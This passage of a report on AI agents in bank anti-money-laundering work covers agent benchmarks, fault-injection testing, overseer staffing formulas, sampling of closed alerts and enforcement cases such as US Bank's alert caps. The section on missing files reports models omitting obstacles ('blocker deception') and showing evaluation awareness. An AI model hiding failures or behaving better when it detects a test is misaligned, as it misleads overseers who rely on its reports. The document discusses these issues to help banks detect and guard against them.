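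The same adjustment might narrow the gap in money laundering, but it wouldn't give the model access to the other 11 accounts. In *Inside PRAGMA*, Dubach concludes that such models need network-aware components beside them. Dubach also points out that the result doesn't describe the AML system Revolut runs.

An agent has an advantage here because it can look up one account after another. *AMLBench*, which is unrelated to Bretton's similarly named test, measures how well agents do this. It turns 24 cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025 into tracing exercises, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. The agent starts with an average of 14 known transfers. It then has up to 50 rounds to search for others and work out where money was split, combined or exchanged. At the end, it submits a list of the transfers it attributes to the case.

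The researchers ran an agent built on GPT-6 Astra once on each case. On average, 80.8% of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 59.7% of the transfers it should have. Results varied widely between cases.

| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers submitted | Submitted transfers that were correct | Relevant transfers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCX | 129 | 112 | 100% | 87% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
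| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 17% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% |

A reviewer who checked entries from the agent's Bybit list would find almost all of them correct, but the list leaves out 99% of the relevant transfers. The agent also found less than 2% of the relevant transfers in the other two very large cases, Upbit and PlusToken. In Bitpoint, it mixed the relevant transfers with hundreds of irrelevant ones.

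In the BadgerDAO case, the agent came across all 189 relevant transfers during its search but submitted only one, the clue it had started with. More searching wouldn't have helped here, so a bank that tests an agent needs to compare what the agent retrieved with what it reported.

The researchers also ran four OpenAI models on Bybit. GPT-6 Astra reported 52% of the relevant transfers it came across, while each of the others reported less than 5%. This difference doesn't show up in the accuracy of the transfers they submitted, which was between 87% and 95% for all four.

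These scores are a limited guide to alert review. An investigator doesn't need all 199,518 transfers to see that something is wrong at Bybit. The agent also started from a known incident, so *AMLBench* doesn't test whether it would have detected suspicious activity on its own. The answer key is also debatable in places. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent saw 193 relevant transfers that it didn't submit, but 192 of them had a value of zero. Leaving out the zero-value transfers may well have been sensible.

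A bank should still test the agent separately on alerts that involve many accounts. Some of these alerts should resemble the case of the 12 customers above, where no single customer's history looks suspicious. The agent should also have to list the accounts it did not examine, so that a reviewer can tell whether it finished the investigation or stopped early.

### Missing files and failed searches

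An agent may also fail to mention that something prevented it from doing its work, and a newer model can be worse at this even if it is better overall. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, these models, released in November 2026, left out obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

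Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) also lists a test called "Broken Search Tool".

A broken search tool is a serious problem in AML work. If the news search fails while an agent is checking a customer, the agent may write "no adverse news found", the same sentence it would write after a successful search that found nothing. A reviewer who reads only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

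To test whether an agent reports missing evidence, a bank can take 200 alerts with settled answers and run each one twice, once with everything working and once with a deliberate fault. Engineers might remove the customer's file, make the news search return an error, cut off the account history after the first page, or replace an ownership document with an unreadable scan. The missing item should matter to the decision. The bank then counts how often the agent reports the problem and escalates, reports it but closes the alert anyway, or doesn't mention it.

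Suppose the agent fails to mention 12 of the 200 faults, or 6%. At 10,000 alerts a month, a one-day failure of the news search would affect about 480 alerts, and the records for nearly 30 of them would show no sign of the failure.

Faults introduced to test an agent should look real. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, as discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, an obviously artificial fault will make it look better than it is. Shadow running is a good time to introduce faults, because the alerts are real and the agent's decisions have no effect.

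Sometimes the bank's own software causes an agent's false report. If a database returns an empty list when it is down, even an honest agent will report that the customer has no earlier alerts. The bank should fix this first, so that a failed search returns a different response from a search that finds nothing.

The tool that closes alerts can then check the log and block the closure if a required search failed. This check covers only searches that someone thought to require. The agent still has to notice an unreadable page in the middle of a document, so the bank needs both the check and the test.

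### When to release an agent

A bank should write down its criteria before it sees the test results, because a team that has spent months building an agent will find reasons to accept results that fall just short. Someone outside that team who has the power to refuse should make the decision. The thresholds below are judgements for a single type of alert, and a bank with riskier customers may want stricter ones.

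| What to check | A reasonable standard |
|---|---|
| Missed suspicious alerts | The top of the agent's likely range is below the analysts' miss rate on the same alerts |
| The most serious cases | No misses among true sanctions matches and other cases chosen in advance |
| Innocent alerts escalated | No more than Level 2 can investigate on time |
| Written records | Reviewers can defend at least 95% of closures from the evidence cited |
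| Missing data | No closures after a required search fails |
| Consistency | At least 98% of alerts get the same decision in all of five runs |
| Stopping | Staff can halt the agent and reopen a full day's closures within an hour |

The first criterion is deliberately strict. An agent that misses 30 of 300 suspicious alerts has a measured miss rate of 10%, but its true rate is likely between about 7 and 14%. The agent passes easily if analysts miss 30% of the same alerts, but fails if they miss 12%, because its likely range extends above that. The bank can then run a larger test to find out whether the agent is better.

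The bank should apply the criteria to each type of alert separately, since good results on thousands of name matches can hide poor ones on a few dozen company networks. If the models in Bretton's test do as badly on the bank's own alerts with ten or more counterparties, they will fail the standard for written records by a wide margin. An agent that fails the criteria can still gather records for an analyst, who then makes the decision.

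## Working out how many overseers are needed

Once agents start closing alerts, people have two regular jobs left in the first review. They read the alerts that agents escalate, and they re-examine a sample of the alerts that agents close. A bank can estimate how many overseers it needs by adding up the minutes both jobs take and dividing by the minutes each person has:

overseers = alerts × [escalation rate × minutes per escalation + (1 − escalation rate) × share sampled × minutes per sample] ÷ (working minutes per person × target utilisation)

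Working minutes are the time a person has for reviewing after leave, training and meetings. Target utilisation is the share of those minutes that the bank plans to fill.

### A bank with 100,000 alerts a month

All the figures in this example are assumed. Agents handle 100,000 alerts a month and escalate 15% of them. Overseers spend 20 minutes on each of those 15,000 alerts, or 300,000 minutes in total. They also recheck 5% of the 85,000 alerts the agents closed, at 10 minutes each, which adds 42,500 minutes. Each overseer has 120 hours a month for this work, and the bank plans to use 85% of that time, or 6,120 minutes. Dividing 342,500 by 6,120 gives 56 overseers.

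Without agents, analysts would have to read all 100,000 alerts. At 20 minutes each and the same utilisation, that would take about 327 people, so the agents seem to cut the team by 83%.

This comparison slightly overstates the saving from using agents, because the average alert should take less time than the average escalation. If the average alert took analysts only 10 minutes, the bank without agents would need about 163 people, and the saving would fall to two thirds.

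The formula also leaves out all work after the first review. Suppose 3% of the alerts end in a SAR, and each SAR takes 1.98 hours, FinCEN's low estimate. Unless agents shorten that work too, the bank needs another 58 people whether or not it uses agents. Counting those 58, the department shrinks from 385 people to 114 with agents, or by 70%.

McKinsey expects people to coach the agents as well as handle exceptions. If coaching takes a tenth of each overseer's reviewing time, the number of overseers needed rises from 56 to 62.

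The result is much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. Each row below changes only one.

| Assumption changed | Overseers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| Agents escalate 10% of alerts | 40 |
| Agents escalate 20% of alerts | 72 |
| Each escalation takes an hour | 154 |
| People re-examine 10% of closures | 63 |
| People re-examine no closures | 49 |

Escalations take up 88% of the overseers' time. Reviewing the whole sample takes only seven people, so cutting the sample would do little to shrink a bank's team.

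The time per escalation is the easiest figure to get badly wrong. More than half the respondents in Liminal's survey spend at least an hour on each alert. If a bank plans for 20 minutes and reviews take an hour, it will have only a third of the people it needs. It can measure the actual time during the limited release, when people review every closure anyway, as long as it times complete reviews and includes those that take an afternoon.

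It can also be hard to tell from averages where the work comes from. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 alerts are simple and 10,000 are about networks of companies. Agents escalate 10% of the simple alerts, which take 10 minutes each, and 60% of the network alerts, which take 35 minutes each. This still comes to 15,000 escalations at an average of 20 minutes, but the network alerts take up 70% of the escalation time. If the number of network alerts rises by half, the bank gets only 5% more alerts overall but needs 17 more overseers. It is safer to run the formula separately for each type of alert and add up the results.

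### What one overseer can cover

An overseer with 6,120 minutes a month can read 306 escalations, or about 15 per working day, but that leaves no time to sample closures. An overseer who also samples closures can cover roughly 1,800 alerts a month at the example bank.

One person could oversee all 100,000 alerts only if the agents escalated no more than 0.3% of them and nobody checked the rest. That might be acceptable for a queue of name matches that are almost all plainly innocent. In AML monitoring, perhaps 2 to 4% of alerts merit a SAR, so the agents would close most of the alerts the bank ought to report.

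Under the same assumptions, the formula gives 0.84 of a person for a small firm with 1,500 alerts a month. The firm should still have at least two people who can do the job, because the agents keep working when one person is ill or on holiday.

### Why a full schedule produces a long queue

Planning to fill only 85% of overseers' time leaves them hours to catch up after a busy period. They need those hours because alerts arrive unevenly, some take much longer to read than others, and spare time on a quiet morning can't be saved for a busy afternoon. A finance director may well think this wasteful and ask for 100%, but filling more of the schedule leaves less time to catch up.

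If escalations arrive at random and vary widely in length, queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait for a single overseer as the average reading time multiplied by utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation). With an average reading time of 20 minutes, an escalation waits an average of 20 minutes before the overseer opens it at 50% utilisation, and 380 minutes at 95%. The table gives average waits in working time, using the equivalent formula for teams that share a queue.

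| Utilisation | One overseer | Four overseers | 56 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 minutes | 7 minutes | Under a minute |
| 85% | 1.9 hours | 23 minutes | Under a minute |
| 95% | 6.3 hours | 1.5 hours | About 4 minutes |
| 99% | 33 hours | 8 hours | About half an hour |

A large team copes much better because somebody is nearly always about to become free. This favors letting overseers share one queue over giving each person their own set of agents. It is also a problem for banks that hope to get by with very few people, since a team of four needs more slack than a team of 56 to answer equally fast.

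These waits are underestimates if agents work through the weekend, because the formula assumes that alerts arrive only while people are at work. At the example bank, agents would escalate about 500 alerts a day, so the team would find about 1,000 new ones on Monday morning. Reading these would take all 56 overseers about six hours, which is their whole reviewing day, leaving no time for Monday's own escalations.

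Small changes in the agents' behaviour can also use up the team's spare capacity. If a new version of the agent escalates 18% of alerts instead of 15%, the same 56 people go from 85% utilisation to over 99%. If it escalates 20%, the work exceeds the team's full capacity by 36,800 minutes a month, and the backlog of unread escalations grows by about 1,840 a month. After a year, the entire team would need more than a month to clear it. A cautious American bank, which counts its 30 days for filing a SAR from the agent's conclusion, would by then be filing nearly all its SARs late.

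Shinhan Bank America had a similar problem without agents. According to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*, regulators found that its AML department was chronically understaffed, which contributed to late SARs and a sizable backlog of alerts.

A bank with too few overseers may not see such a backlog, because overseers can read faster to keep up. They may also skip the sample, since nobody is waiting for the result. A manager who watches only the length of the queue would conclude that the team was coping.

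### Fan-out and 20 agents per person

Researchers who study how people control robots have a different way of finding the limit. Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out in the early 2000s, which estimates how many robots one person can manage at once:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. If a robot can explore a building for ten minutes by itself and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help five others in the meantime and so manages six in total. The formula adds 1 to count the robot that the operator is helping now.

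If one person manages McKinsey's 20 agents, each agent gets three minutes of attention per hour and must work acceptably alone for the other 57. If an agent closes one case a minute, the overseer has three seconds for each case. Nobody can check a case that quickly, so the overseer has to leave nearly all of them unread.

Suppose the overseer reads only escalations and spends 20 minutes on each. At three minutes per agent per hour, the overseer can read one escalation from each agent every 6 hours and 40 minutes. Each agent handles 400 cases in that time, so it can escalate only 0.25% of them, and the overseer has no time left for sampling.

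At the example bank's escalation rate of 15%, each alert takes an average of 3.4 minutes of human time, counting both escalations and samples. One person could therefore keep up with 20 agents only if each agent took about 68 minutes per alert, compared with 20 minutes for an analyst. At that pace, the 20 agents together would do the work of about six analysts.

The original formula also assumes that a robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who studied people controlling several drones, counted the time each drone waits for its operator as part of the interaction time. If an agent that needs three minutes of help first waits three minutes for it, the fan-out falls from 20 to between 10 and 11. AML agents lose less by waiting, because an agent can start another alert while the escalated one sits in the queue, but the delay still affects the customer and leaves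 less time before the filing deadline.

A bigger difference between robots and AML agents is that an agent's neglect time is hard to observe. A neglected robot usually gets stuck or drives into something, so the operator can see that it needs help, but an agent that has begun to close the wrong alerts carries on at the same speed. A bank that puts 57 minutes into the formula is assuming that the agent works well for that long, and it can check this only by re-examining cases.

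For this reason, fan-out is better for rejecting an implausible ratio than for choosing one. To choose a ratio, a bank could have the same overseers supervise 5, 10 and 20 agents in different weeks, mix in alerts with known answers, and compare the share of the agents' mistakes they catch. The right number of agents is the largest at which that share doesn't fall. The result will apply only to the kind of alert tested and to agents working at the same speed.

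### Adjusting the agents to fit the team

A bank is meant to use the formula by deciding which alerts deserve a person's attention, counting them and hiring enough people to read them. But a bank with a fixed budget can also use it in reverse, starting with the team it has and working out how many escalations that team can handle.

Suppose the example bank can afford only 30 overseers instead of 56. With the 5% sample in place, they have time for about 6,850 escalations a month, so the escalation rate has to fall from 15% to just under 7%. An engineer could do this in an afternoon by telling the agents to escalate only when the evidence of wrongdoing is strong. The agents would then close about 8,150 more alerts a month that would have gone to a person under the bank's original criteria.

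If one in 20 of those extra closures is truly suspicious, the bank misses about 400 more suspicious alerts a month. The 5% sample would include only about 20 of them. Managers would mostly notice the shorter queue and lower costs.

Reducing escalations is sometimes justified. If overseers read 2,000 escalations about customers with matching names and different birth dates, and all of them prove innocent, the bank has a good reason to let agents close alerts of that type. The bank needs this kind of evidence before it reduces escalations, because a full queue doesn't show that the alerts in it are innocent.

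### US Bank's alert caps

US Bank adjusted its monitoring to fit the size of its staff long before AI agents were available. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives an unusually detailed account of this, including the bank's internal memos.

From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank configured its monitoring software to produce a set number of alerts each month. It ran 22 rules for unusual activity and capped the six that produced the most alerts. When one of those rules reached its limit, activity below the cut-off produced no alert, however suspicious it was. Another setting blocked new alerts on an account under these rules for 90 days after its last one, even if that alert had led to a SAR.

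The bank had between 25 and 30 AML investigators for much of this period, and still only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. Some left because the bank paid less than its competitors. An AML employee noted that the number of alerts the bank worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

In December 2009 the bank's AML officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The AML officer expected alerts to rise by 47% and law enforcement inquiries by 123%, and asked again about more staff in April 2010. The chief compliance officer instead set the level of monitoring to match the bank's existing staff.

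US Bank also had good evidence that the caps were causing it to miss crime. Investigators regularly reviewed a sample of activity just below the cut-off, a method called below-threshold testing. In November 2011, AML staff concluded that half the transactions they had reviewed this way over the past year had led to a SAR. The usual estimate for ordinary alerts is only 2 to 4%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps.

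Managers hid the problem from people who might have fixed it. The chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a 2013 presentation for the chief executive. When new officials took over the AML programme, their predecessors told them that the regulators knew about the practice and had at least tacitly approved it. In fact, the OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

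The bank later re-examined old transactions, mostly from a few six-month periods. This produced more than 24,000 alerts it had never reviewed and 2,121 late SARs covering over $700 million. The caps accounted for 1,528 of those reports. The rest came from other gaps, such as unmonitored transfers by people who weren't customers.

FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million. The combined penalties from FinCEN, the Justice Department and bank regulators came to $613 million after allowing for overlaps, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). Thirty more investigators at an assumed $150,000 a year each would have cost $22.5 million over five years. Doubling the team might not have been enough, but the bank could have hired many times that number with $613 million.

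FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. According to Banking Dive, Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, said that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that the caps were dangerous.

Agents could have made first reviews inexpensive enough for US Bank to remove its caps and have agents read every alert, which would surely have been better than suppressing alerts. But agents make a cap much harder to recognise. US Bank's limits were numbers in a configuration file, and an examiner could ask why they were there. An instruction telling an agent to escalate "only clear cases" can have the same effect while looking like ordinary guidance.

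A bank can guard against this by recording the reason and the evidence for every change that lowers the escalation rate, and by requiring approval from someone who doesn't control the staffing budget. It can also adapt the test that US Bank abandoned, by having overseers review a sample of the alerts that the agents came closest to escalating and count how many should have gone to a person. If that share is high, the bank needs to escalate more alerts and find people to read them. Sampling closed alerts more widely is a separate task, with its own method for deciding how many to check.

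### Staffing in the penalties of 2026

Software that closes alerts after they fire can cause the same trouble. In May 2026 the OCC issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, a New York bank whose payments business had grown a great deal since 2020. The bank's automated triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", according to Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026). The OCC found that some of those alerts should have received further review, and it criticised the bank's AML staffing and independent testing. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

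This is probably the closest precedent for agents that close alerts. The bank's system closed alerts it should have passed on, and the staffing and testing that might have caught this were weak. A high closure rate alone doesn't show a problem, since most alerts are false alarms.

Staffing was also an issue in the October 2026 Bank of America case, though less clearly than in the US Bank case. The U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026) has a higher total in its headline because it includes the OCC's $750 million twice. FinCEN credited that sum towards its own $1.2 billion penalty.

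The clearest finding on staffing comes from an earlier stage of the case. In its December 2024 order against Bank of America, the OCC (2024) cited a "failure to ensure sufficient resources dedicated to case investigations". It also found that the bank had failed to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should lead to an investigation. The US Bank case involved the same two problems, but the OCC's citing both does not show that Bank of America chose its thresholds to suit its staffing levels.

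In October 2026 the OCC put more emphasis on skill. It found that the AML officer and staff lacked sufficient expertise, and that the bank had known for years that it wasn't passing potentially suspicious activity to investigators. Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reports the Treasury's broader accusation that the bank put revenue first and minimised its compliance resources. Understaffing was therefore part of the background to the penalty, alongside failures in monitoring, training and audit, but it isn't possible to say how much of the $1.21 billion it accounts for.

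Bank of America has since moved 1,000 people from other units to fix the problems and make the work more efficient, according to its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, quoted in *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work* (Azhar, Basil and Schroeder, 2026). The bank must also have a third party check past transactions for suspicious activity it missed, so some of the work it didn't do at the time will still have to be done.

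The bank admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it had wilfully broken the law between January 2018 and July 2025. Reckless disregard counts as wilful, so FinCEN doesn't have to show a bad motive or even knowledge of the violation. Before it penalised US Bank, FinCEN had told the industry that it considered caps based on staff numbers reckless. A manager who lowers the escalation rate because the team is at capacity would therefore find it hard to present the decision as an honest mistake.

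The OCC has also penalized other banks partly for weak staffing. Orrick (2022) reports that staffing was among the failings behind the OCC's $60 million penalty against USAA's bank. A week before the Bank of America announcement, the OCC fined American Express's bank $350 million for failings that included inadequate resources and staff without enough expertise, according to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026).

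The findings on expertise matter for small teams because the staffing formula treats all overseers as equally skilled. When agents close the easy alerts, the 15,000 that remain each month are mostly the ones that need an experienced analyst. If the example bank fills its 56 posts with analysts who have only ever cleared name matches, each escalation may take 40 minutes instead of 20, and the bank would need 105 analysts.

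## Checking closed cases for missed crime

Launderers won't report that an agent wrongly closed an alert about them, so the bank has to look for these mistakes itself. It can't reread every closed alert, so it checks a sample, a practice called quality sampling. A small sample proves much less than most people would guess.

### What a clean sample proves

The example bank's agents close 85,000 alerts a month. Suppose an overseer re-examines 300 of them, picked at random, and finds nothing wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bank can then say only that the error rate is below about 1%, which allows for up to about 850 wrong closures a month. If 1% of all closures were wrong, each case in the sample would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

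A shortcut for this calculation is to divide three by the number of clean checks. The table applies it to the example bank, at ten minutes per check.

| Clean checks | Error rate could still be | Wrong closures a month | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,550 | 17 |
| 300 | 1% | 850 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 255 | 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 85 | 500 |
| 4,250 (a 5% sample) | 0.07% | 60 | 708 |

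American bank examiners reason the same way. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) has them choose a tolerable error rate in advance and work out the sample size from it. If they find no errors in the sample, they may conclude that the true rate is below the tolerable one, but not that it is zero.

If 3,000 of the month's 100,000 alerts are truly suspicious, an error rate of 1% of closed alerts, or 850 wrong closures, means that the agents miss 28% of the suspicious ones. A bank that reports "no errors in 300 cases" to its board should also report the 28% figure.

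The number of cases checked matters far more than the percentage. A small firm with 1,500 alerts a month might check 5% of its closures, which is about 64 cases. If 45 of its alerts are truly suspicious and its agents wrongly close all of them, there is still about a one in ten chance that the sample contains none of them. A firm this small should check a far larger share or combine its results over many months.

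### Finding 100 wrong closures among 85,000

Now suppose the example bank's agents are good and miss only about 3% of suspicious alerts, which means they wrongly close 100 a month. If the overseer checks a random sample of 300 closures each month, the sample has about a 30% chance of including any of these mistakes. On average, the overseer would take more than three months to find the first one. By then the agents would have wrongly closed over 300 alerts.

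The 5% sample would contain about five of the 100 wrong closures. It would almost always contain at least one, so the bank would know that it has a problem, but the other 95 or so would stay closed. The count is also only a rough guide to the total. If the bank finds five, its best estimate is 100, since the sample covers one case in 20, but the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 230. If the agents made 50% more wrong closures, the sample would contain seven or eight instead of five, and the bank couldn't distinguish that increase from normal monthly variation. Reviewers can also overlook errors in the sample, which makes the estimate too low.

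Random sampling is therefore useful for measuring missed crime but poor at catching it. It catches more when the bank follows up each mistake. The OCC handbook tells examiners to look for the root cause of an error and ask whether several errors share one. If a reviewer finds that an agent closed an alert because it confused a shell company with a well-known firm of the same name, the bank can search all its closures for that name. Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, so one wrong closure may well lead the bank to dozens of others.

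If a predictive score suppresses low-ranked alerts before the agents see them, the bank has to sample those alerts too. They aren't among the 85,000, so no sample of the agents' work will include them.

### Checking more where the risk is higher

If a bank checks an even 5% sample of its closed cases, reviewers spend most of their time on simple cases about ordinary customers. The OCC handbook advises examiners to cover riskier areas more heavily, and a bank can do the same with its closed cases. In the table, the bank still checks 4,250 cases but chooses more of them from the groups where mistakes are likely. The numbers of wrong closures are invented, and a real bank wouldn't know them.

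| Closures | Number | Wrong | Share checked | Cases checked | Wrong ones found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers, or ten or more counterparties | 5,000 | 50 | 30% | 1,500 | 15 |
| Other cases where the agent was unsure | 5,000 | 20 | 25% | 1,250 | 5 |
| Everything else | 75,000 | 30 | 2% | 1,500 | 0.6 |
| Total | 85,000 | 100 | 5% | 4,250 | About 21 |

The bank now finds about 21 wrong closures a month instead of five, but the extra checks on complex cases take longer. If the 1,500 cases in the top row take 30 minutes each instead of ten, the bank needs about five more people to check the sample.

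The bank could find decisions the agent was unsure about by running each alert several times to see whether the decision changes, or by looking for closed alerts that a predictive model had scored highly. Either method is probably better than asking the agent how confident it is, because an agent can be confidently wrong.

To estimate the total number of wrong closures, the bank has to correct for the uneven selection. It divides the number of wrong closures it finds in each group by the share of that group it checked, then adds the results. If it finds 15, 5 and 1 in groups checked at 30%, 25% and 2%, the group estimates are 50, 20 and 50, for a total of 120. Without this correction, the bank would apply the overall rate of 21 errors in 4,250 checked cases to all 85,000 closures and estimate that 420 were wrong, 3.5 times the corrected estimate.

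Each wrong closure found among the ordinary cases counts as 50 in the estimate. In more than half of all months, the sample will contain no wrong closures of this kind, which lowers the estimate to about 70. So although the weighted sample finds four times as many wrong closures as the even sample, its estimate of the total is hardly better. Both estimates are typically off by about 40 in either direction. A bank that mostly wants to catch crime should weight its sample heavily, but one that wants a reliable miss rate has to keep checking many ordinary cases.

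Ordinary cases are still worth checking, even though 1,500 checks there find less than one mistake a month. Without those checks, the bank would never learn about those 30 wrong closures. It would also be relying entirely on its own idea of which customers are risky, and launderers have good reason to look ordinary.

Within each group, the selection must be random. In an example from the OCC handbook, examiners sample a set of 100 commercial loans by checking all four of the most doubtful loans and ten from each of two larger groups. They find five errors among the 24. They may report the five errors, but they may not conclude that a fifth of the 100 loans are wrong, because they chose the 24 by judgement. The same applies when an overseer picks closures that "look interesting". This is a fine way to find mistakes, but the bank should leave those cases out of its estimate.

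### Crime that never raised an alert

These samples all come from alerts, so they miss any launderer whose activity never triggered one. The simplified structuring rule ignores cash deposits below $8,000, so a customer who deposits $7,900 every few days never appears in the queue, however good the agents are.

Below-threshold testing looks for these customers. The bank could run a copy of the rule with the lower limit set at $7,000 and see which extra customers it flags. Investigators then take a random sample of, say, 300 and treat each as a normal alert. If nine of them warrant a suspicious activity report, that is 3%, about the same rate as for ordinary alerts, and the bank should lower the limit. If none do, the rate is probably below 1% and the bank can reasonably leave the rule alone.

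US Bank, which capped its alerts to match its staffing, got results far worse than 3%. According to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the bank's tests of transactions below its alert limits regularly found that more than 25%, and as many as 80%, should have led to a report.

The bank's later review of old activity produced only about one report for every 11 alerts, probably because the tests had covered activity close to the thresholds. The rate just below a threshold may not apply much further down.

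Loosening a rule only reveals the kind of crime the rule was meant to catch. US Bank let non-customers send Western Union transfers from its branches, but its monitoring system didn't cover those transfers, so no change to a threshold would have flagged them. Even when employees raised concerns about particular transfers, nobody investigated.

A bank could also investigate random customers who have never had an alert, but launderers are so rare that people can't review enough of them. If one customer in 10,000 is a launderer, 1,000 full reviews have only about a 10% chance of including one. Agents could read the histories of 50,000 such customers, who would include about five launderers at that rate, and pass the few hundred strangest cases to people. This search would miss some of the five, but most banks would currently find none of them.

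### AI checks on every closure

Some vendors offer to replace sampling with a second AI that reviews every case. Bretton's *Replace your AML BPO in 60 days*, an advertisement for banks that outsource their alerts, promises "100% quality control" and says typical outsourcers check 5 to 15% of cases. It also promises results with "no sampling, no inference".

An AI checker could be very good at finding mistakes. Suppose it reviews all 85,000 closures and flags half of the 100 wrong ones, along with 1% of the correct ones. People would then spend 150 hours reading about 900 cases and would find 50 wrong closures. The even 5% sample takes 708 hours and finds five.

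But the bank would still be assuming that the closures the checker accepts are correct. If the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the agents, it might object to only ten of the 100 wrong closures. People would confirm those ten, and the bank would conclude that its agents make almost no mistakes. Bretton AI's own test gives good reason to worry about this, because all the models failed many of the same cases.

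The checker's criteria also matter. Bretton reviews each case against the bank's own scorecard. If most items on a scorecard concern paperwork, such as whether the file cites a source for the customer's income, a wrongly closed case with tidy records will score high. Whoever does the checking, the bank should keep separate counts of closures that should have gone to a person and closures with poor records.

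It is sensible to use both methods. The AI checks every closed case, and people read the ones it flags as wrongly closed. People also check a random sample of all closures without knowing what the AI concluded. Over a year, a 5% random sample would contain about 60 wrong closures. The AI check would be worth keeping if it had flagged 40 of them, but if it had flagged only six, the "100%" on the bank's dashboard would mean very little. At the example bank, reading the flagged cases would take about one and a half people on top of the seven who already check the sample.

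### Using what outsiders know

Police, courts and other banks discover criminals without relying on the bank's rules or agents, so their discoveries are a good test of both. Whenever the police ask about a customer, or a newspaper reports an arrest, the bank can review how it handled that customer. If no alert fired, the rules have a gap. If an alert fired and an agent closed it, the bank has found a miss that its sample probably didn't include. If an investigator raised concerns and the bank still filed no report, better agents wouldn't have helped.

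The last of these happened at US Bank with Scott Tucker, whose companies made illegal payday loans and took in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2012. Tucker hid the money in accounts under the names of companies that Native American tribes nominally owned. The U.S. Attorney's Office describes outside warnings to the bank, including subpoenas from regulators and September 2011 news reports on Tucker's business. After those reports, a bank investigator told supervisors that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies".

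The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no report. It left Tucker's other accounts open and opened new ones, and another $176 million flowed in. Even a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission in April 2012 didn't prompt a report. The bank filed one only after it received a subpoena from federal prosecutors in November 2013.

A court convicted Tucker in October 2017, six years after the news reports. A bank that waited for convictions would be judging agents it had already replaced. Police requests and news reports arrive much sooner but are less reliable, because some of the people they concern are innocent. None of these sources covers undiscovered crimes, so they can't give a true miss rate.

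Even so, the numbers can be informative. If outsiders identify 24 of a bank's customers as suspected launderers in a year, and the bank had already reported 15 of them, it missed nine, or 38%. With so few customers, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be a serious weakness in the bank's controls.

Other banks' reports would be an even better comparison, because they concern the same customers at about the same time. The reports are confidential, so a bank can't normally see them, but investigators can. In November 2026, this comparison badly damaged Revolut.

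### The Milan order on Revolut

On 16 November 2026, a Milan court placed the Italian business of Revolut Bank UAB, the group's Lithuanian bank, under judicial administration for a year. Reuters reviewed the 39-page ruling, and The Straits Times published its account as *Italian court places Revolut unit under supervision over money laundering* (2026). The court said that inadequate safeguards had let 24 people, some under investigation and others with convictions, conceal €41.9 million between 2021 and 2026. Rival lenders filed 265 suspicious transaction reports about the 24 during that time, while Revolut filed none.

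The court cited "serious deficiencies" in Revolut's controls and described the failings as "embedded in a stable management model, repeatedly applied over time". Colliander (2026) reports in *Maffiapengar genom Revolut* that the court found negligence but no intent by the bank or its managers. Revolut isn't under criminal investigation, and the measure is meant to prevent further crime rather than punish the bank.

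The court also drew on spot checks of recent criminal cases, which Il Post's *Come si è arrivati all'amministrazione giudiziaria per Revolut* (2026) describes.

| Case | Reports from other banks | Reports from Revolut |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people arrested in October on charges of tax evasion and laundering drug money | 273 | 0 |
| A sample of 24 account holders, January 2023 to July 2024 | 112 | 0 |
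| 22 suspects in a tax fraud in the metals trade | 107 | 0 |

These groups may overlap, so adding up the reports would be wrong. One account linked to the October arrests, with more than €17 million, had generic payment descriptions and suspicious counterparties, both warning signs that ordinary monitoring should pick up.

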